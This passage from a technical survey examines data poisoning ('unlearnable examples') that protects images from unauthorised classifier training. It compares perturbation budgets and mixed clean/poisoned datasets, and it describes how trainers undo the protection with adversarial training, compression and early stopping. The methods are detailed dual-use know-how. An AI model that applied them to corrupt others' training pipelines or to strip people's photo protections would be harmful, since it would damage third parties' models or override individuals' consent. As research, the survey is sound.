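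Taken together, these tests suggest that people who look for the noise at 8/255 can often find it but don't much mind it. The results don't support calling the noise imperceptible. This much noise may be acceptable for a profile picture but perhaps not for a photographer selling prints. None of the tests measured what people notice when they scroll past a picture without expecting it to have been altered.

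### How protection changes with the budget

Fowl and colleagues tested adversarial poisoning at two perturbation budgets and gradient alignment at up to three. All the figures are clean accuracy for a ResNet-18, so lower means stronger protection.

| Method and dataset | No noise | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial poisoning, untargeted, CIFAR-10 | 94.56% | 40.14% | 6.25% | – |
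| Adversarial poisoning, class-targeted, CIFAR-10 | 94.56% | 23.79% | 7.25% | – |
| Gradient alignment, CIFAR-10 | 93.16% | 68.15% | 55.34% | 43.14% |
| Adversarial poisoning, untargeted, ImageNet | 66.56% | 45.07% | 36.63% | – |
| Adversarial poisoning, class-targeted, ImageNet | 66.56% | 3.57% | 1.45% | – |
| Gradient alignment, ImageNet | 65.70% | – | 37.58% | 27.49% |

On CIFAR-10, adversarial poisoning with a perturbation budget of 4/255 protects slightly better than gradient alignment at 16/255, which lowers image quality by another 12 dB. A better method can therefore improve both protection and image quality.

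Class targeting matters more when the perturbation budget is small. On CIFAR-10 it makes no useful difference at 8/255, but at 4/255 it lowers accuracy from 40.14% to 23.79%. It also lowers accuracy at 4/255 for the other four networks in that test, from 34–53% with untargeted noise to 21–28% with class-targeted noise.

On ImageNet, a model trained on images with class-targeted noise at 4/255 reaches 3.57% accuracy. Halving the noise limit from 8/255 to 4/255 therefore raises the model's accuracy by only about two percentage points, while improving the images' peak signal-to-noise ratio by 6 dB. This is the most useful result in the table for someone protecting ordinary photographs, because ImageNet pictures are much larger than CIFAR-10's 32-pixel images. Fowl and colleagues call this noise almost imperceptible, though most of Redgrave and Czajka's participants could spot noise of that size.

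The gradient-alignment figures depend on how the protector computes the noise. When Fowl and colleagues estimated the target gradient instead of computing it on the whole dataset, ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 74.11% at 4/255 and 29.62% at 16/255. For the protector, the first result is worse than the corresponding figure in the table and the second is much better.

The trade-off also holds for newer methods. *Full spectrum Unlearnable Examples via Spectral Equalization* (2026) reports that raising the perturbation budget steadily lowered test accuracy towards random guessing, and that small perturbations were imperceptible but less effective, while large ones visibly degraded the images.

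### Why accuracy can drop suddenly

Feng and colleagues tested DeepConfuse on the MNIST digits with budgets from 0 to 0.3 of the pixel range, in steps of 0.05. Clean accuracy dropped suddenly once the budget passed 0.15, or about 38 colour levels. The CIFAR-10 figures above show no such drop, although two or three budgets per method are too few to rule one out.

Accuracy depends on whether the correct class scores highest, not on its margin over the other classes. Noise can therefore shrink the network's margin on clean pictures without affecting accuracy until the margin reaches zero, which happens at 6.1/255 in the worked example with strong and weak features. As the budget grows, accuracy drops sharply if most pictures have similar margins and gradually if the margins vary widely. Handwritten digits on a black background are more alike than photographs of animals and vehicles, which would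 fit the difference between the two datasets' curves.

Competition between the digit and the noise could also produce a threshold. Feng and colleagues found that their trained networks had fitted the noise. A network that learns whichever signal lowers the loss fastest may rely on the digit when the noise is faint, and on the noise when it is strong enough to be easier to learn.

Feng and colleagues instead conjecture that the drop is connected to a theoretical result that limits a network's error under perturbations of up to 0.10. The result suggests that noise below some size cannot hide what makes a digit recognisable. They don't test this, and their experiments use ordinary training, which has no such guarantee.

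### Why limits of different kinds don't compare

A budget of 8/255 is an L∞ limit, which caps the largest change to any single pixel value. Some methods instead use an L2 limit, which caps the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and others set no limit. A ranking that mixes the three can be misleading.

The convolution-based method CUDA blurs all the images of a class with the same randomly generated filter, so that a network learns to recognise the filter instead of the object. In Liu, Chen and Zhang's tests on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 trained on CUDA images reached 24.74% clean accuracy, almost the same as the 24.82% for error-minimising noise at 8/255. But CUDA changed pixel values by about 21.87 levels on average, and its images had a PSNR of 18.8 dB and an SSIM of 0.80. When they clipped CUDA's changes to 8/255, accuracy rose to 87.45%, four points below training on clean images.

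Clipping puts CUDA at a slight disadvantage, because a blur changes pixels most at the edges of objects, where clipping removes most of its effect. A method designed for 8/255 might do better. Still, the comparison shows that CUDA's original score depends on a much larger change to the picture.

Autoregressive noise on CIFAR-10 has an L2 limit of 1, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a picture's 3,072 values, that allows a change of about 4.6 levels each and a PSNR of 34.9 dB, which is gentler than changing every value by 8/255. But an L2 limit allows the noise to concentrate on a few pixels. In *Unlearnable Faces*, a method with an L2 limit changed at least one value by 43.7 levels, more than five times the maximum for the L∞ methods. The same L2 limit is also stricter for larger pictures. At 224 by 224 pixels, a limit of 1 allows only about 0.7 of a level per value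 if the noise is spread evenly, which rounding to whole levels could largely erase.

Switching to another formula doesn't solve this, because how easily people notice a change also depends on where it falls. Sen and colleagues altered 288 red values in a photo of a cat. People needed a median change of 62 levels to notice when the values were scattered at random, but only 37 when they were around the cat's eyes. Any formula based only on the sizes of the changes gives both patterns the same score at equal strength. Sen and colleagues also tested SSIM and distances between a deep network's features, and neither matched what people saw.

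### Smaller and uneven budgets

If visibility depends on the picture, a protector could concentrate the noise where people are least likely to notice it. *VIP* (2025), a method for hiding parts of an image from models that interpret pictures and text, sets no fixed limit on its noise. It scored better on image quality than noise with a fixed limit of 0.2, or 51 levels. *VIP* attributes this to texture, since noise shows most in flat areas and a single limit for the whole picture doesn't account for this. *VeilLens* is more selective, changing only 19.7% of the pixels.

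Research on protection against image generators also uses smaller budgets. Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025), in *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization*, compared protections for face photos and paintings at a budget of 4/255. They warn that noise which steers a generator towards a fixed pattern may leave visible traces of that pattern, which a skilled person could use to recover the original image.

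*Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) lowers the perturbation limit to 2/255 and adds a limit on LPIPS. Its protected images have a PSNR of 45.1 dB, an SSIM of 0.990 and an LPIPS of 0.010, far better than any of the face protections at 8/255. The comparison is unfair to the face protections, because the noise in this paper acts as a trigger for a generator specially trained to respond to it. Someone who publishes photos to strangers can't count on the strangers' generators having that training.

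None of these four projects involves spoiling a classifier's training, so they don't show that uneven noise would work as error-maximising protection. The best evidence that such protection can work with a small budget is still Self-Ensemble Protection (2022), which uses checkpoints from the surrogate's training. With a budget of 2/255, it cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 14.68%, and Redgrave and Czajka's participants mostly failed to see noise at that budget. However, that test altered every training image, and such faint noise may be easier for a trainer to remove.

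## What happens when only part of the training data is perturbed?

To perturb a whole training set, a protector has to control every image in it. A social media company comes close to this on its own site, but Fowl and colleagues point out that a scraper may have copied some images before the protection began, or may have others from elsewhere. Huang and colleagues expect that only some web users would apply the noise, and suggest that someone might want to protect only one class of medical images. In all these cases the trainer has a mixture of clean and perturbed images.

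When the training data mixes clean and perturbed images, accuracy on clean test images is a poor measure of protection by itself. A network trained on 5,000 clean and 45,000 perturbed images may score 85%, but it might have scored almost as well if trained on the 5,000 clean images alone. It is better to compare a network trained on the clean part with one trained on the whole mixture. If the second network is no more accurate, the perturbed images did not improve training.

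### Worthless images or a worse model

A protector may want its images to add nothing to the trainer's model, or it may want them to make the model worse than it would have been without them. Liu, Chen and Zhang find both goals in the literature, and some papers treat lower accuracy as always better. Liu et al. prefer the first goal, under which a model trained on 30% clean and 70% perturbed images should perform as if it had been trained on only the clean 30%.

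Perturbed images can be worthless for training, or they can make the model worse than if they had been left out. The difference hardly matters when every image is perturbed, because the trainer gets a useless model either way. It matters a lot when perturbed images are mixed with clean ones. Someone who objects to having their photos used only needs the photos to be worthless for training, but a company that wants to stop competitors from building a working classifier needs its images to make the model worse, unless the competitors have very few clean images of their own.

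### Adding perturbed images to clean ones

Fowl and colleagues tested mixtures in 2021 using adversarial poisoning with a budget of 8/255. The table shows clean accuracy.

| Clean share of the data | CIFAR-10, clean part alone | CIFAR-10, whole mixture | ImageNet, clean part alone | ImageNet, whole mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82.30% | 85.34% | 45.18% | 47.81% |
| 20% | 87.90% | 88.23% | 53.48% | 54.24% |
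| 50% | 92.48% | 92.20% | 62.79% | 61.20% |
| 80% | 93.90% | 93.65% | 64.65% | 63.95% |
| 100% | 94.56% | – | 65.70% | – |

The CIFAR-10 network scored 6.25% when all its training images were perturbed. When a tenth of the images were clean, it scored 85.34%, so the protection no longer stopped the trainer from getting a good classifier.

The noise does much better if the goal is only to make the perturbed images worthless for training. On CIFAR-10, adding the 45,000 perturbed images to the clean tenth of the data raised accuracy by 3 points, whereas the same images without noise would have raised it by 12. On ImageNet, the perturbed images added 2.6 points, compared with 20.5 without noise. When half or more of the data was clean, the perturbed images lowered accuracy by 0.25 to 1.6 points, a harm that a trainer would barely notice.

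Huang and colleagues ran the same comparison with error-minimising noise and found that adding the perturbed images always raised accuracy slightly. With 80% of the images perturbed, accuracy was 86.85%, compared with 84.30% from training on the clean 20% alone. Li, Xu and colleagues also found that adding perturbed images usually gave a small gain, but their own method, BAIT, lowered accuracy slightly when 10% to 30% of the images were perturbed.

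Liu, Chen and Zhang repeated the test in 2026 with several kinds of noise. In these CIFAR-10 results, 90% of the images are perturbed.

| Noise | Clean tenth alone | Whole mixture | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising | 69.36% | 70.37% | 1.0 |
| NTGA | 70.04% | 71.49% | 1.5 |
| Autoregressive | 77.96% | 79.55% | 1.6 |
| Self-Ensemble Protection | 77.96% | 82.47% | 4.5 |
| Robust error-minimising | 70.05% | 74.86% | 4.8 |
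| Adversarial poisoning | 71.08% | 80.40% | 9.3 |

The accuracy from the clean tenth alone varies by up to 9 points between runs, so small differences in the last column mean little. Adversarial poisoning still stands out because its mixture beat every clean-only score. The trainer's gain was three times what Fowl and colleagues had measured, probably because a network trained on this noise still learns useful features, as the tests with a retrained last layer showed, and the clean images supply the correct labels for them.

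Even so, the perturbed images helped far less than clean ones would have. Liu, Chen and Zhang found that, with their own linear-surrogate noise (PIL), adding 45,000 perturbed images to 5,000 clean ones helped less than adding another 5,000 clean images would have. They give a looser bound for mixtures with 10% to 80% clean data, where the perturbed images helped no more than adding clean images equal to 20% of the dataset would have. Their figures imply a similar rate for adversarial poisoning. Training on 5,000 clean and 45,000 perturbed images gave 80.40% accuracy, and training on 10,000 clean images alone gave 80.49%, so the perturbed images helped about as much as another 5,000 clean ones.

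### Why the clean images still work

Liu, Chen and Zhang offer a theorem to explain why perturbed images don't stop a network from learning from clean ones. Let ρ be the share of the training images that are perturbed, $L_u$ the average loss on them, and $L_c$ the average loss on the clean images. The trainer minimises

$$L(\theta)=\rho\,L_u(\theta)+(1-\rho)\,L_c(\theta)$$

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes the weights by $-\eta\nabla L$. If the step is small, the clean loss changes by the inner product of its own gradient with that movement:

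$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\,\big[\rho\,\nabla L_c\cdot\nabla L_u+(1-\rho)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2\big]$$

The first term in the brackets is the effect of the perturbed images, and the second is the effect of the clean ones. The theorem assumes that the two gradients are orthogonal, or at right angles, at every point in training. The first term is then zero, which leaves

$$\Delta L_c \approx -\eta\,(1-\rho)\,\|\nabla L_c\|^2$$

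The perturbed images neither raise nor lower the clean loss, so it falls as it would if the trainer had used only the clean images with a lower learning rate. With 90% of the images perturbed, that learning rate is a tenth of its usual value.

The derivation is simple, so the result depends almost entirely on the assumption, for which the evidence is mixed. In Liu, Chen and Zhang's measurements, the cosine between the two gradients fell from between 0.62 and 0.73 before training to within 0.1 of zero by the tenth epoch for all eight kinds of noise. With adversarial poisoning, the gradients stay closely aligned for about three epochs, which fits the 9-point gain in the table.

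The measurements also come from comparing each image with its own perturbed copy, in networks trained only on perturbed images. In a mixed training set, the clean and perturbed images are different pictures, and training takes the network through different weights.

Even a small cosine can matter. If the two gradients are equally long, the effect of the perturbed images relative to that of the clean ones is ρ/(1−ρ) times the cosine. When 90% of the images are perturbed, a cosine of 0.1 gives the perturbed images nine tenths of the effect of the clean ones.

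The size of the perturbed images' gradient may explain more than its direction. Yu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearnable Examples Detection via Iterative Filtering*, found that a network trained on a mixture of perturbed and clean images fits the perturbed ones sooner. Once the loss on those images is close to zero, their gradient is small and has little influence, whatever its direction.

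The same formula shows how hard it is for a minority to do harm. To make the clean loss rise in a given step, the perturbed images need a gradient that points away from the clean one and is long enough to outweigh it. If it points in exactly the opposite direction, it must be more than (1−ρ)/ρ times as long:

| Share of images perturbed | Length needed, relative to the clean gradient |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 |
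| 50% | 1 |
| 10% | 9 |

DeepConfuse and gradient alignment both try to produce an opposing gradient of this kind. The theorem assumes that such attempts fail, so it can't rule out noise that succeeds.

### Protecting one whole class

Perturbing a small share of the images can have a large effect if they make up a whole class. Huang and colleagues added error-minimising noise to all the bird pictures in CIFAR-10, a tenth of the data, and left the other nine classes clean. The trained network misclassified most clean bird photos, and nearly all of them when the noise was class-wise. Its accuracy on the other classes hardly changed. Liu, Chen and Zhang got the same result with PIL, and found that the network's predictions for birds were almost random.

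When the same share of perturbed images is spread at random over all the classes, the network still has thousands of clean images of each class, but it has none of a class whose images are all perturbed. The share of a class that is perturbed therefore matters more than the share of the dataset. This helps individuals, because in face recognition each person is a class.

Huang and colleagues also tried protecting a class without access to the rest of the trainer's data. They made the noise for ship pictures using CIFAR-10, then added those pictures to the 100 classes of CIFAR-100. The network couldn't recognise ships at the end of training, but earlier it had recognised about 60% of them. A trainer who stopped early might have kept some of that ability.

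None of these tests covers a class that is only partly protected. If someone perturbs all their own photos but their friends post unaltered photos of them, that person's class contains both kinds, and the CIFAR-10 results suggest that the network would learn from the clean photos.

### Fifty people among ten thousand

The face-recognition experiments come closest to the situation of an individual protecting their own photos. Huang and colleagues, and later Fowl and colleagues, perturbed the training photos of 50 randomly chosen people in WebFace, a dataset of 10,575 people, and left everyone else's photos clean. The trained network identified those 50 people correctly 16% of the time with error-minimising noise and 8% of the time with adversarial poisoning.

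Fowl and colleagues give 86% as the clean accuracy. Huang and colleagues had reported the same figure for the 10,525 unprotected people, so it is probably the accuracy on those people, not on the other 50 before they were protected. Either way, the drop is very large, and the protected people were less than half a percent of the total.

We can't tell from the 8% and 16% which kind of noise protects individuals better, because the two groups of protectors had different knowledge. Huang and colleagues had only photos of 100 people from another collection, CelebA, whereas Fowl and colleagues' surrogate had been trained on WebFace, the trainer's own source of photos. A private person would rarely have such a good surrogate.

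Both scores measure how well the network names people from a fixed list it trained on. Verification is the task of deciding whether two photos show the same person by comparing the features the network computes for each. Huang and colleagues found that their partly protected model still verified the 50 people well, though less well than everyone else. The model had learned to tell faces apart by training on the other 10,525 people, and Huang and colleagues cite earlier work in which 2,622 people were enough for that.

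Face verification failed only when the whole collection was perturbed. The area under the curve (1 for perfect verification, 0.5 for guessing) then fell from 0.9975 to 0.5321. Perturbing one person's photos can therefore stop a model from learning to name that person, but it can't stop a company from training a good face matcher on other people's photos and then using it on that person.

*Preventing Unauthorized Use of Proprietary Data* directly tests gradient alignment on face matching, using CelebA. The recogniser was trained only on perturbed photos, then had to identify people it had not trained on, whose reference photos were clean. The table also includes larger perturbation budgets, a second surrogate, and verification accuracy on two other face datasets, where guessing would score 50%.

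| Budget | Surrogate | Identification, CelebA | Verification, LFW | Verification, AgeDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 91.02% | 97.93% | 85.40% |
| 8/255 | ResNet-18 | 85.54% | 95.20% | 76.88% |
| 8/255 | ResNet-50 | 79.53% | 86.75% | 63.78% |
| 16/255 | ResNet-18 | 61.53% | 76.03% | 59.45% |
| 32/255 | ResNet-18 | 39.77% | 70.55% | 59.87% |

A larger surrogate made the noise noticeably more effective, but at 8/255 the recogniser still worked, even though the protector had altered all the training data. Reducing identification to about 60% took twice the usual budget. Fowl and colleagues argue that a drop of a few points can still matter commercially. That is plausible for a company protecting its lead over rivals, but such a drop would be of little help to someone trying to avoid identification.

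### Noise meant to harm a mixed-data model

Two groups have designed noise specifically for mixtures of clean and perturbed data. In *Beyond Full Poisoning*, Yu and Sakuma (2024) argue that the two levels of the usual objective conflict when the trainer has clean images, because the inner problem lowers the loss on clean images while the outer problem is meant to raise the loss on clean images of the same kind.

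Their method, parameter matching, gives the protector a target model to steer towards.

1. Collect some clean images to stand in for the ones the trainer will have.
2. Train a bad model on those images together with the protector's own images, giving the protector's images random wrong labels.
3. Train a second model on the stand-in images and the perturbed images with their correct labels.
4. As both models train, adjust the perturbations to bring the second model's weights closer to those of the bad one.

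Yu and Sakuma report accuracy drops of more than 30% on mixtures of clean and perturbed data, which none of the seven older methods they tested achieved. But the protector needs clean images that resemble the trainer's.

The other approach is the Bayes-error optimisation that Zhang and colleagues published in November 2025. The Bayes error is the error rate of the best possible classifier, which always picks the most probable class $c$ for an image $x$:

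$$\mathbb{E}_x\big[1-\max_c p(c\mid x)\big]$$

The Bayes error, the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve, is above zero when the same image could belong to more than one class. Zhang and colleagues estimate it from the training images by adding up each image's similarity to the other images in each class. The share of the total similarity that falls outside the largest class is that image's contribution to the estimated error. Suppose an image has similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to two cats and 0.5 to a dog. The cats account for 75% of the total, so the image contributes 0.25. If a perturbation changes the similarities to 0.6, 0.4 and 1.0, the two classes are tied and the contribution rises to 0.5.

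The protector uses projected gradient ascent to raise the average of these contributions, keeping each change within 8/255. For photographs, the protector measures similarity using ResNet-18 features rather than pixels. On CIFAR-10, the estimated Bayes error rose from 0.057 to 0.245.

| CIFAR-10 training data | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| All images clean | 95.12% |
| All images perturbed | 28.12% |
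| Clean half alone | 91.16% |
| Clean half plus error-minimising half | 92.51% |
| Clean half plus Bayes-error half | 69.68% |

Adding the perturbed half lowered the trainer's accuracy by 21 points. When every image is perturbed, the method is weaker than adversarial poisoning, but it still works on other networks, reducing accuracy to between 18.14% (VGG-19) and 30.54% (MobileNetV2). Zhang and colleagues also report lower accuracy at every mixing ratio they tried, including on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

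Zhang and colleagues prove that their procedure doesn't lower the estimated Bayes error of the training images, and that it can still raise this error when some images must stay clean. But the trainer's model is judged on ordinary photographs, whose Bayes error doesn't change. Mislabelling a random fifth of the training images would also raise the Bayes error of the training data, yet a classifier that learned the most common label for each kind of image would still be right. The 69.68% is therefore an experimental finding that the theorem doesn't explain.

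The 21-point drop is also an outlier. In Liu, Chen and Zhang's tests with half the images perturbed, accuracy stayed between 88.7% and 90.6% for all eight kinds of noise. If perturbing half the data can lower accuracy by 21 points, the gradient from that half can't have been orthogonal to the gradient from the clean half throughout training. Neither group tested the other's noise, so an independent repeat of the half-and-half experiment would be valuable.

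This harm also gives the trainer a reason to look for the perturbed images. A trainer who found and removed them would be back at 91.16%.

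## Can the trainer undo the protection?

On CIFAR-10, the trainer can usually undo the protection. Liu, Chen and Zhang tested eight kinds of noise in 2026. A ResNet-18 trained in the ordinary way on the perturbed images reached 9% to 30% accuracy on clean images. They then tried converting the images to greyscale, compressing them and training adversarially. For each kind of noise, at least one of these steps raised accuracy to 82% or more, compared with 91.45% for ordinary training on clean images. The best step depends on the noise, and some steps need far more computation than others.

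### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a network learns to classify every image within a budget around each training image. Tao, Feng and colleagues (2021), in *Better Safe Than Sorry*, explain why this should undo a protector's noise. The trainer never sees the clean image $x$, but it has the perturbed copy $x+\delta$, and the clean image is at most ε away from that copy. The worst loss among all images within ε of the copy must therefore be at least as high as the loss on the clean image:

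$$\mathcal{L}(f(x),y)\;\le\;\max_{\|x'-(x+\delta)\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathcal{L}(f(x'),y)$$

Adversarial training lowers the right-hand side. If that side becomes low, the loss on the clean image is low too, however the protector computed the noise. Tao and colleagues prove this for whole distributions of images.

The inequality is guaranteed only if the trainer's budget is at least as large as the protector's. If it is smaller, the clean image may lie outside the range the trainer considers. If it is larger, the inequality still holds, but the limit is looser and the network loses accuracy because it is trained to withstand changes the protector never made.

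In the earlier example, with one strong feature and 3,072 weak ones, the best classifier under adversarial training ignores all the weak features. At a budget of 8/255 (0.031), each weak feature in the perturbed data has the value −0.011y. The trainer's own perturbations can shift that value by 0.031 either way, enough to give it either sign, so any weight on the feature lowers the worst-case margin. With the weak features ignored, the strong feature, at its old weight of 0.469, gives clean images a margin of +0.23 instead of −0.46. Tao and colleagues prove a similar result for normally distributed features.

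Their experiments agree with the theory. With class-targeted noise from a fixed surrogate, which is close to adversarial poisoning, ResNet-18 reached 15.70% accuracy after ordinary training and 84.18% after adversarial training. With DeepConfuse's noise it reached 15.76% and 82.84%. Adversarial training on clean images gave 85.18%, so under adversarial training the protector's noise lowered accuracy by only one to two points. Adding random noise of the same size while training on the class-targeted images gave only 17.32%. Fowl and colleagues got a similar result for their own method, 83.01% after adversarial training.

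Most of the remaining accuracy loss comes from adversarial training itself. Fowl and colleagues' 83.01% accuracy is 11.5 points below the 94.56% from ordinary training on clean images, and only slightly above the 82.30% they got by training on only 5,000 clean images. The loss is larger on bigger datasets. They cite a ResNet-50 whose accuracy on clean ImageNet fell from 76.13% to 47.91% with adversarial training, and they expect perturbed images to lower it further.

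Adversarial training also takes a lot of computation. Liu, Chen and Zhang's version runs seven attack steps before each weight update, so it needs about eight times as many passes through the network as ordinary training. They argue that making a scraper use this much computation for a worse model is "a practical victory" for the protector.

The trainer doesn't need to know the protector's exact budget. This table shows clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in Liu, Chen and Zhang's tests, all with a noise budget of 8/255.

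| Trainer's budget | Clean images | Error-minimising | Robust error-minimising | Adversarial poisoning | Self-Ensemble Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 91.45% | 24.82% | 23.24% | 19.11% | 8.94% |
| 2/255 | 88.31% | 87.04% | 29.01% | 80.56% | 80.63% |
| 4/255 | 86.41% | 85.91% | 42.84% | 83.93% | 74.34% |
| 8/255 | 80.59% | 80.21% | 82.67% | 77.77% | 72.17% |
| 16/255 | 60.15% | 62.53% | 62.88% | 60.01% | 63.22% |

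A quarter of the protector's budget was enough to reach 80.56% accuracy against adversarial poisoning, although the inequality guarantees nothing at that size. Half the budget worked best. Tao and colleagues also found that half worked best against adversarial noise, in tests that limited the sum of squared changes instead of the largest change.

### Noise designed to survive adversarial training

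Robust error-minimising noise, made with an adversarially trained surrogate, is the best-known countermeasure to adversarial training. In the table, it limits the trainer to 42.84% accuracy when the trainer's budget is 4/255, but it stops working at 8/255. The inequality predicts this, because at 8/255 the clean image must lie within the trainer's range. The protector can raise that threshold only by making the noise more visible.

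*SoK* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), a review of 187 papers on keeping data out of models, describes several variants. Stable error-minimising noise, for example, trains the surrogate against random changes to the images, so that the noise also withstands corrupted pixels. ADVIN, from 2021, instead targeted and destroyed the resistance to attack that adversarial training is supposed to give. That would matter to a trainer who needs the resistance, but it is weak evidence about clean accuracy.

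This reply doesn't work well for error-maximising noise. Fowl and colleagues found that noise made by attacking an adversarially trained surrogate barely protects even against ordinary training.

Another way round the inequality is to make a change that is larger than the trainer's budget but covers very few pixels. One-pixel shortcut changes a single pixel in each image, in a way that depends on the class. In the comparison by Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *FUSE*, a ResNet-18 trained on these images reached only 11.08% accuracy with adversarial training, but 76.40% with CutMix, a common augmentation that pastes a patch of one training image into another.

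### Compression and greyscale

A much faster countermeasure is to compress the images before training. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* (2023), by Zhuoran Liu, Zhengyu Zhao and Martha Larson, tested JPEG compression and greyscale conversion against 12 kinds of protection. Choosing the better option for each kind restored CIFAR-10 accuracy to 81.73% on average, in about a seventh of the time adversarial training takes.

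JPEG splits an image into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and rewrites each block as a sum of 64 patterns, from flat colour to fine checks. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step and rounds the result to a whole number. The steps are larger for finer patterns and at lower quality settings.

JPEG rounds the strength of each pattern to a multiple of a step size, so a strength below half the step becomes zero. In the standard table for brightness, the step for the finest pattern is 20 at quality 90 and 164 at quality 30. Noise limited to 8 levels per pixel can give a pattern a strength of at most 64, so quality 30 deletes the finest noise completely where the picture has little fine detail of its own. A flat shift of 8 levels also has a strength of 64, but it survives because its step at quality 30 is only 27.

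Fine noise should therefore disappear under compression, while noise made of broad patches should last longer. Converting the images to greyscale can weaken the broad patches, because shifts in different colours can partly cancel. Suppose the noise adds 8 levels to red and blue and subtracts 8 from green over a whole patch. The usual greyscale formula weights red, green and blue by 0.299, 0.587 and 0.114, so the patch darkens by only 1.4 levels.

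Liu, Chen and Zhang measured both effects on CIFAR-10 in 2026. PIL is their own noise, which they made with a linear surrogate.

| Training images | No step | Greyscale | JPEG 90 | JPEG 70 | JPEG 50 | JPEG 30 | JPEG 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 91.45% | 88.84% | 90.99% | 89.74% | 87.87% | 87.67% | 83.90% |
| Error-minimising | 24.82% | 89.15% | 25.75% | 44.15% | 55.12% | 70.94% | 80.94% |
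| Robust error-minimising | 23.24% | 69.35% | 67.21% | 81.64% | 82.85% | 83.56% | 82.79% |
| Adversarial poisoning | 19.11% | 19.38% | 20.10% | 64.80% | 78.69% | 84.01% | 83.14% |
| Self-Ensemble Protection | 8.94% | 9.61% | 12.18% | 64.09% | 83.08% | 87.08% | 82.43% |
| PIL | 12.87% | 17.01% | 35.26% | 41.55% | 50.87% | 58.37% | 76.71% |

Converting images to greyscale completely removes error-minimising noise but has no effect on adversarial poisoning. Compression at quality 90 hardly affects either. But at quality 30, a network trained on adversarially poisoned images reaches 84.01% accuracy, within four points of one trained on clean images at the same setting.

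*Image Shortcut Squeezing* attributes the difference to the surrogate. Networks learn broad patterns early in training and fine detail later. Error-minimising noise comes from a surrogate that has barely begun to train, so it consists mostly of broad patches of colour. Adversarial poisoning and Self-Ensemble Protection attack surrogates that were trained on clean images and are vulnerable to changes in fine detail.

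Robust error-minimising noise, the best of these methods at resisting adversarial training, loses most of its effect under compression at quality 90, which hardly changes how a picture looks. PIL resists compression better than the others, but adversarial training at 4/255 brought test accuracy to 83.36%. A trainer with a few hundred clean labelled images could find out which countermeasure works best.

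Compression could also weaken the noise by accident, for example when an individual uploads protected photos to a site that recompresses them. A social media company can avoid this problem by adding the noise after compression.

The protector can include compression when optimising the noise, as adversarial poisoning already does with crops and flips. *Image Shortcut Squeezing* tested such adaptive noise and concluded that it is not an ideal solution.

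### Spreading the noise across all frequencies

FUSE, which Cai and colleagues presented at ICML 2026, is a more thorough attempt. A generator network makes the noise. At each training step, the method deletes a random band of frequencies from the perturbed image before giving it to the surrogate, so the noise in the remaining bands must be effective without it. Another term rewards noise whose energy is spread evenly over all frequencies. The last component links the surrogate's prediction from the low frequencies to its prediction from the high ones.

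Cai and colleagues tested the protection with a low-pass filter, which deletes all detail finer than a chosen limit. With FUSE, the filter raised ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 only from 9.41% to 10.13%. When they removed the random deletion from FUSE, the filter raised accuracy to 57.35%, so the random deletion provides most of the resistance to filtering. With GUE, the two-level method that tries to raise the loss on clean images, the filter raised accuracy from 13.25% to 41.97%.

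They describe existing methods in general as dependent on high frequencies, but their results don't show this for error-minimising noise on CIFAR-10. The filter raised accuracy there only from 16.42% to 23.56%, as expected for noise made of broad patches.

FUSE resists JPEG less well than the filter. With both applied, accuracy was 10.98% at quality 90, 31.60% at quality 30 and 54.56% at quality 10. Clean images gave 82.24% at quality 10, so the trainer still loses almost 28 percentage points of accuracy at that setting. GUE gave 74.53% at quality 30.

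The adversarial training result is harder to interpret. Cai and colleagues report 10.80% accuracy on clean images for FUSE, compared with 84.80% for error-minimising noise. If the trainer's perturbation budget was 8/255 or more, Tao and colleagues' inequality applies, and the network's accuracy on the clean copies of its training images can't be lower than its worst-case accuracy on the perturbed ones. In that case, a network with 10.80% accuracy on clean images must have failed at its own training task. The trainer would notice this failure and try something else, whereas ordinary training on perturbed images appears to go well. The adversarial training figures for the older methods are also identical to those in *Image Shortcut Squeezing*, so they may not come from the same training routine as the FUSE result.

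FUSE is a form of error-minimising noise because it lowers the surrogate's loss, and Cai and colleagues didn't compare it with adversarial poisoning. A protector making error-maximising noise could delete random frequency bands inside the PGD loop in the same way. It is unclear whether the noise would still work if forced into low frequencies, because the features it exploits seem to lie mostly in fine detail.

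### Augmentation and early stopping

Ordinary data augmentation does little against error-maximising noise. Fowl and colleagues tried several kinds that they hadn't used when making the noise.

| Step during training | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random noise of up to 8/255 | 6.55% |
| Cutout (blanks out part of the image) | 8.11% |
| CutMix | 10.09% |
| Gaussian smoothing | 11.94% |
| Mixup (blends two images and their labels) | 15.86% |
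| Differentially private training | 24.61% |

Differentially private training limits how far any one image can move the weights and adds noise to the gradients. It did best here but still left the network almost useless. In Liu, Chen and Zhang's tests, adversarial poisoning kept ResNet-18's accuracy between 11.64% and 21.47% under eight augmentation settings. Error-minimising noise was easier to undo, with accuracy reaching 48.26% under Mixup and 57.64% when they shuffled the colour channels.

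Gaussian smoothing removed less of the protection than JPEG compression did, which is surprising because both weaken fine detail. A likely reason is that smoothing shrinks each pattern by a fixed factor, which the network's early layers can learn to reverse. JPEG rounds weak patterns to zero, so they can't be recovered. Fowl and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and a stronger blur might have given a different result.

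Vision transformers seem less vulnerable to begin with. Zhang, Xia and colleagues trained a small one from random weights on adversarially poisoned images, and it reached 35.13% accuracy, compared with 9.10% for a ResNet-18. The transformer reached 77.57% when trained on clean images, so the poisoning still cut its accuracy by more than half.

Early stopping requires no change to the images. In Sandoval-Segura and colleagues' 2022 tests, 250-step noise was about seven times less effective at epoch 8 than at the end of training. The trainer needs only a few clean labelled images to find this accuracy peak. With 100 of them, a measured accuracy near 57% has a standard error of about five points, so the trainer could easily tell the epoch-8 model from the final one. But the epoch-8 model would be far worse than one trained on compressed images.

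### Projection and detection

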